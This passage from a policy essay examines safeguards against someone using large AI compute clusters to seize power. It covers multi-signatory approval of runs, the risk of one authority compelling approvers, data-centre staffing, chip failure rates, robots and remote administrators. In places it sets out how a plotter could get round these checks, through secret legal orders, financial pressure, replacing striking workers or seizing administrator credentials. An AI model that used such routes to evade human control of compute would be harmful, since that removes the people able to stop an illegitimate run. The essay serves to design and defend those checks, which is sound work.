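Truman and Trump both lost at the Supreme Court, but their measures remained in force while the judges deliberated. In the Anthropic case, the government obeyed Judge Lin's first order for the five months before her final ruling, but someone carrying out a coup might not obey such an order.

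An approval rule could make delay work against the government instead. While the approvers withhold their signatures, the chips stay blocked and the government has to wait for the court. But if the approvers sign under protest, the run can begin. If they sign a three-month licence and a court rules in their favour after 27 days, the licence still has about two months left, and the chips' owner can block any message cancelling it. One-week licences would give the approvers four chances to refuse in the first 28 days, making it easier to correct a signature given under threat.

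### One authority and five signatures

Legal compulsion can affect all the approvers at once, which changes the earlier calculation. In the five-approver example, each person had a 30 per cent chance of consenting to an illegitimate run, and a 4-of-5 rule stopped 97 per cent of such runs. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one authority can compel every approver. When it can, the run always passes. When it can't, the approvers decide independently as before. The chance that an illegitimate run passes is

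0.20 + 0.80 × 0.031 ≈ 0.22.

The rule therefore stops only about 78 per cent of illegitimate runs. The 20 and 30 per cent figures are invented, but a stricter quorum can't remove the problem.

| Rule | Illegitimate runs that pass if approvers are independent | With a 5% chance of common compulsion | With a 20% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 20% |
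| 8 of 11 | 0.4% | 5% | 20% |

The share of illegitimate runs that pass can't fall below the chance that all the approvers are compelled together, however many signatures a rule requires. If that chance is 20 per cent, requiring all five signatures instead of four out of five stops only another 2 per cent of illegitimate runs. Choosing approvers who are harder to compel together, so that the chance falls to 5 per cent, stops another 14 per cent.

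It also helps if the authority can reach only some of the approvers. The results below are for the 4-of-5 rule, with the same 20 per cent chance that compulsion succeeds.

| Approvers the authority can compel | Illegitimate runs that pass |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 or 5 | 22% |

### Choosing approvers whom nobody can control together

If a run needs consent from k of n approvers, no authority should control more than the smaller of k − 1 and n − k, so that none can start or block a run alone. That limit is one approver under a 4-of-5 rule and three under an 8-of-11 rule, so with the larger group a country could have several approvers and still be unable to start or block a run alone. If an authority had a 20 per cent chance of compelling three of the eleven, about 1.5 per cent of illegitimate runs would pass.

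The refusal cases suggest four ways one authority could control several approvers. The first is through their jobs. Google could dismiss the protesters because it employed them. Approvers should therefore work for different organisations, and no approver's job should depend on the developer that wants the run.

The approvers should also live under different legal systems. The Defense Production Act can reach every American cloud provider, so five approvers from five such companies might offer no more protection than one if the president issues an order. An approver abroad is less exposed to that law but can still face other American pressure. In 2025 the United States sanctioned several judges of the International Criminal Court. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, said he lost accounts with American companies and had trouble with European banks. The court's arrest warrants for Israeli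 leaders, which had angered the US government, were still in force at the end of the year.

An authority can gain control through money, without any legal order. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars because its customers feared losing government work. An audit firm that earned most of its income from the government or from AI companies would have a similar reason to give in. Approvers could instead receive their budgets several years in advance, from a fund that neither the government nor the developers could cut.

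The power to appoint approvers matters less if it doesn't include the power to dismiss them. In 2025 Trump removed members of independent federal boards whom Congress had protected from dismissal without good cause. That May, the Supreme Court let two of the removals take effect while the lawsuits continued. A law that calls an approver independent may therefore provide little protection. Having state governments appoint some of the approvers could help, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't order state officials to carry out its programmes.

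Independent approvers might still agree to an illegitimate run. Microsoft and Anthropic both had written restrictions before their disputes began, which probably made it easier for them to refuse and explain why. An approval law could list the grounds for refusal, such as that the model obeys one person or that senior officials are exempt from its safeguards. An approver could then cite the law instead of accusing a president of planning a coup.

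### Refusals that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often approvers would refuse to help a coup. They concern contracts and contested uses of technology, and the companies mainly risked losing business. During a coup, an approver might refuse more readily because the wrong would be more obvious, or less readily because soldiers were threatening them.

The public record also leaves out people who refused or gave in quietly. In 2007 the American government secretly ordered Yahoo to hand over foreign users' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo refused and fought the order in a secret court, but complied in 2008 after the government threatened to fine it 250,000 dollars a day. It couldn't publish the details until 2014. Many such disputes may still be secret, so nobody can tell from the known cases whether the chance of consent is 30 per cent or very different.

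### What forcing the issue into the open can achieve

Supporters of approval rules can reply that a veto is useful even if a government eventually overrules it, because a president who has to threaten several independent people will find it harder to keep a plan to seize power secret. Forethought argues that leaders may only consider seizing power if they see a clear opportunity, and that safeguards could prevent such opportunities. The prospect of a public fight with the approvers could help prevent them.

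The Anthropic dispute supports part of this reply. Open threats against one company quickly alerted many people outside it who had knowledge or influence. Within eight days of Anthropic's lawsuit, outsiders had filed briefs on its behalf in the Washington court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They included employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, retired senior military officers and 149 former judges.

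Yahoo's experience shows how a government could avoid that reaction by compelling people in secret. An approval law could make this harder by requiring the chips to accept only signatures that appear in a public log, along with any legal order behind them. Approvers could also regularly state in public that nobody had threatened them, and stop if that changed. A government might still force them to lie, but it would need more people to help with the deception.

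A warning is useful only if the people who receive it can still act on it. Before a ruler has an AI workforce, a few weeks' delay could let legislators meet, courts issue orders and soldiers decide whom to obey. If AI systems have already replaced many soldiers and officials, far fewer people will be able to respond.

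## Whether data centres will go on needing people

A ruler whose AI systems had replaced soldiers and officials would still depend on the people who keep the computers running. Those people could stop work even if no law gave them a veto. But a large data centre employs few such workers, and their employers are trying to automate much of what they do.

### Who works in a large data centre

Announcements of new data centres often add construction jobs to permanent ones, which makes the permanent workforce look much larger than it will be. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, found that a large site can need thousands of people to build it but often only dozens to a few hundred to run it. The figures below for El Paso and north-west Louisiana are Skinner's. Construction Owners gives those for Abilene, a site built for OpenAI, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta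 Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives those for Hyperion, Meta's largest AI training cluster.

| Site | Permanent jobs expected | Construction jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | over 300 | over 4,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | about 300 | about 6,000 |
| Amazon, north-west Louisiana | 750 | 2,250 |
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,000 | 7,500 |

These numbers are forecasts, and Gizmodo notes that companies often quote such numbers to get tax breaks. KPEL, a local radio station, reports that Meta does not expect Hyperion to reach 1,000 permanent jobs until 2036. Microsoft's actual headcount across all its Texas data centres was 325 in early 2024, though it expected 791 employees and contractors by the end of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The highest forecast is for an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where Rep. Arrington's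 office (2025) expects more than 1,600 on-site jobs.

Far fewer people are on site at any one time than a data centre employs. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each. A site with 300 staff would have about 70 at work on average, and probably fewer at night.

According to Meta's *One Year In* (2025), the staff at Hyperion will include electricians, cooling specialists, server and network technicians, security guards and engineers. The technicians replace failed parts, while the electricians and cooling specialists maintain the building. Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle has advertised for at least 35 technicians, three site leads and a physical security manager at Abilene. Abilene also needs people to run its own turbines. The engineers who administer the software can work anywhere, so these local job counts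 probably exclude most of them.

A small workforce could therefore support a large number of AI workers. Epoch AI expects the Shackelford campus to have the computing power of 3.6 million H100s by late 2028. By the cautious estimate used earlier, 2 million H100s would be enough to match the working hours of the US federal civil service. If the AI systems could do that work, a ruler would need the cooperation of 1,600 people in Shackelford County instead of 2 million officials.

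Those people would at least be hard to replace. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, found that 53 per cent of the operators it surveyed had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 per cent a year earlier, and that 38 per cent lacked electrical skills, up 13 percentage points since 2023 (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Global Data Center Survey 2026*). In the United States, half of technician vacancies stay open for more than a month (Hale, 2026, *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*). The shortage gives technicians more bargaining power now but also gives operators a reason to automate the work.

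### How long the chips would last

Chip failures alone would take months to cripple a cluster whose staff had walked out. The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a language model it trained on 16,384 H100 chips. Training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected. Only three needed significant manual work, because software handled the rest.

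Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Meta's table contains a small error: it gives the share due to faulty chips as 30.1 per cent, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 per cent. The counts themselves add up correctly. They imply a yearly failure rate of

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent. At a constant yearly rate r, the share of chips still working after t years is e^(−rt). After 90 days without repairs, that is about 98 per cent.

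Some of the chips that the calculation counts as lost would still be usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery from faults, cites data showing that engineers could restart the job on the same hardware to clear 22.7 per cent of failures at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and 73 per cent in a study of 256 chips.

On the other hand, one faulty chip can take working ones out of service, because operators usually remove a whole server for repair. A server commonly holds eight chips, as in the 63-server cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). If nobody could repair the server, all eight would stay idle.

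Newer data also suggest larger losses. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recent Meta job on about 32,000 chips, 78 per cent of them due to hardware. With 100,000 chips, it reports a failure every 18 minutes. Assuming eight chips a server, that is 6.4 a day per 1,000 servers, nearly three times the rate in the smaller job. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many of the failures need repair by the vendor.

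The table shows how much of a cluster would still work if nobody repaired anything. The two rows for Meta's newer jobs count only hardware failures and assume that these make up 78 per cent of all failures at both sizes.

| Failure data | What each failure removes | Working after 90 days | Working after a year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 | One chip | 98% | 91% |
| Llama 3 | A server with eight chips | 84% | 48% |
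| IBM | The failed hardware | 86–94% | 54–78% |
| Meta, 32,000 chips | A server with eight chips | 85% | 52% |
| Meta, 100,000 chips | A server with eight chips | 64% | 16% |

The server rows probably overstate the losses, because they are calculated as if every failure permanently removed a different server. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, 37 interruptions came from just seven machines. Still, the table suggests that a deserted cluster would keep most of its capacity for three months and might lose half or more within a year. A plotter could therefore use the cluster for a few weeks with little loss of capacity, but would need repairs to govern with it for years.

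Frequent failures also waste the capacity that remains, at least in training. When all the chips work in step, one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a 100,000-chip job took up to 10 minutes, so with a failure every 18 minutes the cluster did useful work only 44 per cent of the time. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so only the group with the fault has to restart. Inference is easier to keep going, since a failed server stops only the copies of the model running on it.

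Network faults follow a similar pattern. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. But only about 5 per cent of those links would fail in 90 days. Alibaba's links fail much less often, at 0.057 per cent a month according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and 0.051 per cent of its switches have a critical error or crash each month.

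### Cooling and power

The building could fail much sooner than the chips. On 30 August 2023 a dip in mains voltage stopped the five chillers cooling two halls of a Microsoft data centre in Sydney. Only one of the two spares worked. Less than three hours later Microsoft decided to shut down equipment in both halls, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reported that Microsoft had three people on site that night and admitted this was too few to restart the chillers in time.

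Microsoft then raised the night team from three to seven. But it described the increase as temporary, until it had changed the chillers' control system to prevent failed restarts, according to Data Center Dynamics. The site needed the extra technicians only because its software had a fault.

Staff at AI data centres may have less time to react to a cooling failure, because many of these centres cool their chips with liquid. Uptime Institute (2026) warns that a liquid-cooled server may overheat sooner when the cooling pumps lose power, and that one cooling failure can affect several servers. An operator told Data Center Dynamics that the pipes, joints and valves add ways for the system to fail. The engineering firm Cundall explains that tanks of chilled water can provide some extra time while the chillers restart.

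Power problems are the most common cause of serious outages. Among the operators in the Uptime survey who had suffered an outage in the past three years, 56 per cent blamed power for the worst one. To guard against such failures, 44 per cent of operators typically install a complete second set of power equipment, and 40 per cent install one extra unit. After a walkout, the first breakdown would use up some of this reserve, and nobody would restore it.

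The survey allows a rough guess at how long a site might run without staff. About 47 per cent of operators had an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years. At a constant rate, that means a 5 per cent chance of such an outage in any 90 days. Many operators have several sites, so the chance for a single site is probably lower, but these sites also had staff to deal with small faults before they spread. If a walkout made outages ten times as frequent, the chance of getting through 90 days without one would be about 60 per cent.

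Designers can improve those odds by planning for a building with no staff. For two years, from 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept more than 800 servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled container on the seabed off Orkney, where nobody could repair them. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, though they were ordinary servers, which are much easier to cool than AI chips.

### How few people a ruler would need

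A walkout also has to be nearly complete to stop a data centre. It seems plausible that ten technicians could keep a 300-person site going for a month, given the size of Microsoft's night team in Sydney. If so, even if each worker independently had only a 5 per cent chance of staying, there would be a more than 90 per cent chance that at least ten stayed. Under a 4-of-5 approval rule, by contrast, two refusals are enough to block a run.

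The ruler could also bring in replacements. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air-traffic controllers. Supervisors, military controllers and non-strikers kept more than half of the country's flights going. Army electricians could probably restart a chiller or refuel a generator, though they might not be able to repair a failed AI server.

Workers could do more damage by shutting the site down as they left. Only a few people with access to the main breakers would be needed, and restarting a large cluster without experienced staff could take days. But this is a much more serious step than staying at home, and anyone who did it might face prison or worse.

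### Robots and AI operators

Meta is testing robots on some of the technicians' work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an August investigation by WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. Since June 2025, a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have practised swapping network cables at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa. At its Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, wheeled robots from ABB remove and reinsert components, a common first fix for a bad connection. Meta is also trying a robotic arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on.

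The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta's older inventory robots can get stuck on corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Workers also complain about the time the robots spend charging. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the most important machines for AI. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had "no provable working solution".

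One Meta worker estimated that a successful cabling robot could take over up to 80 per cent of the workload in some roles, though Techstrong IT points out that this was not a company forecast. Some coverage turned it into 80 per cent of all technicians, a much larger claim, since the estimate left out other roles such as electricians and guards. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that Meta's spokesman, Francis Brennan, replied that "we need more workers, not fewer". Both the worker and Brennan could be right for some years if robots reduce the number of people each site needs while Meta builds more sites.

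Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* describes a more ambitious aim, "self-maintaining datacenters" in which robots would assemble, repair and eventually dismantle the equipment. Microsoft's engineers have started with optical transceivers, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light, and with cleaning and installing optical fibre. One reason for the work is to speed up repairs, which can take technicians hours or days.

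Saving on wages is a weaker reason for operators to want robots, because a technician's salary is trivial next to the cost of a data centre. Hyperion will cost about 50 million dollars for each permanent job, and Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026) puts the usual figure for large AI data centres at 33 million. Operators would want robots even if technicians worked for nothing, because idle chips cost far more than wages.

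Robots may compete with human guards too. Robot dogs costing $300,000 each already patrol some of the largest American data centres, according to *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026).

Operators are more cautious about letting AI run the building. In the Uptime survey, 71 per cent would trust a properly trained system to analyse sensor readings or rank alarms. Only 31 per cent would let it adjust settings, such as cooling temperatures, within fixed limits, and 16 per cent would let it reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment. The share who would allow no AI rose from 6 to 9 per cent in a year. Donnellan and colleagues expect these attitudes to change considerably as operators try specialised tools, which large suppliers are now adding to their management software.

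### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would have no staff on site to walk out. The projects announced so far are small or at an early stage. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip in November 2025. That month Google said it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

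RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) argues that such a project would need autonomous robots, because people on the ground could do only limited work from a distance. But an operator might leave failed chips unrepaired. At the rate at which chips failed during Llama 3's training, about 64 per cent would still work after five years. That assumes that a failed chip wouldn't disable its neighbours and that radiation would do no extra harm, and both conditions would be hard to meet.

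Inspectors couldn't visit a data centre in orbit or padlock its power supply, so only the people sending it commands from the ground could stop a run. The operator would need regular launches to replace old satellites. That would give a rocket company's workers some power over the system, but they would be even less involved in the decision to start a run than today's technicians are.

### Keeping people on purpose

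As robots improve, technicians will lose their power to stop work, but a consent requirement would be unaffected. Operators will buy the robots for ordinary commercial reasons, so this check on power will disappear without anyone having to vote on it. People who want to keep the workers' power to refuse would therefore have to make it a formal right while the workers still have some bargaining power.

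Governments already require people in some automated workplaces. American nuclear power stations must have licensed operators in the control room, and a 2024 federal rule requires a crew of at least two on most trains, although the railway companies wanted more freedom to run trains with one. These are safety rules, but a similar law could require every very large cluster to have several keyholders employed by different organisations. The chips would start only if the keyholders gave their consent, using the kind of signatures described earlier.

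Keyholders on site could notice things that an approver in a distant office would miss, such as unfamiliar guards or a hall that the usual staff are no longer allowed to enter. Technicians can notice them too, which is a reason to keep some even if robots do most of the repairs. Someone could run a secret project at a fully automated site with hardly any witnesses, whereas a site with 300 workers has many potential whistle-blowers.

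The wages would be small compared with the cost of downtime. Filling five posts around the clock takes about 25 people, allowing for holidays and sickness. At 200,000 dollars each, they would cost 5 million dollars a year. By the earlier estimate, a one-gigawatt site loses that much if it stands idle for about six hours.

Delays and mistakes could cost much more. Requiring keyholders to approve every repair would be impractical in a cluster that fails 80 times a day. Asking for their consent to rare steps would work better, such as starting a new cluster, renewing its operating licence or handing control to a new customer. Each keyholder would also be another person a foreign spy could bribe, and a quorum would reduce that risk but not remove it.

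Boredom is another problem, since someone who has approved a routine renewal every week for five years may stop reading the requests. Some airports keep baggage screeners alert by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays. Supervisors could likewise send keyholders an occasional test request that they ought to refuse.

A more basic objection to retaining workers whom the machines don't need is that only the law would keep them there, and a ruler can suspend the law or send soldiers to block the workers from entering. A minimum-crew rule would therefore be a weak way to require consent, unless the chips could not run without the crew's signatures.

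### Administrators who work elsewhere

Keeping technicians may also protect the wrong job, because a few administrators with remote access can already do things that hundreds of people on site can't. In October 2021 a mistaken command during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. The command also cut off the engineers' remote access, so they had to send people into the data centres, where security measures slowed the repair.

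The administrators could stop everything at once, but recovery depended on people who could reach the machines. A plotter would therefore need people from both groups, though only a few from each.

According to Meta's newer data on training, software found and removed most of the faulty servers, but remote engineers often had to investigate silent data corruption manually. In this kind of fault, a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, and an investigation could take from several hours to several days. In one case engineers traced the fault to 32 parameters out of 2 trillion. This work takes rare skills, so a ruler might find these engineers harder to replace than technicians.

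AI could also reduce data centres' dependence on people. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, Meta's diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time, and AI agents might eventually handle the harder cases. An agent that administers a cluster needs the same powerful passwords and keys as a human administrator. Anyone who controls these credentials could start a run without asking a technician or an engineer.

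A human check would work better on these credentials than on the repair work. The two-person controls that cloud companies use for their own staff are a starting point, but both people normally work for the same company. A stronger check would require an outside keyholder to approve any change to the list of people and AI agents who can administer the cluster. Technicians would still be a useful backup, because they could cut the power if the administrators sided with a plotter.
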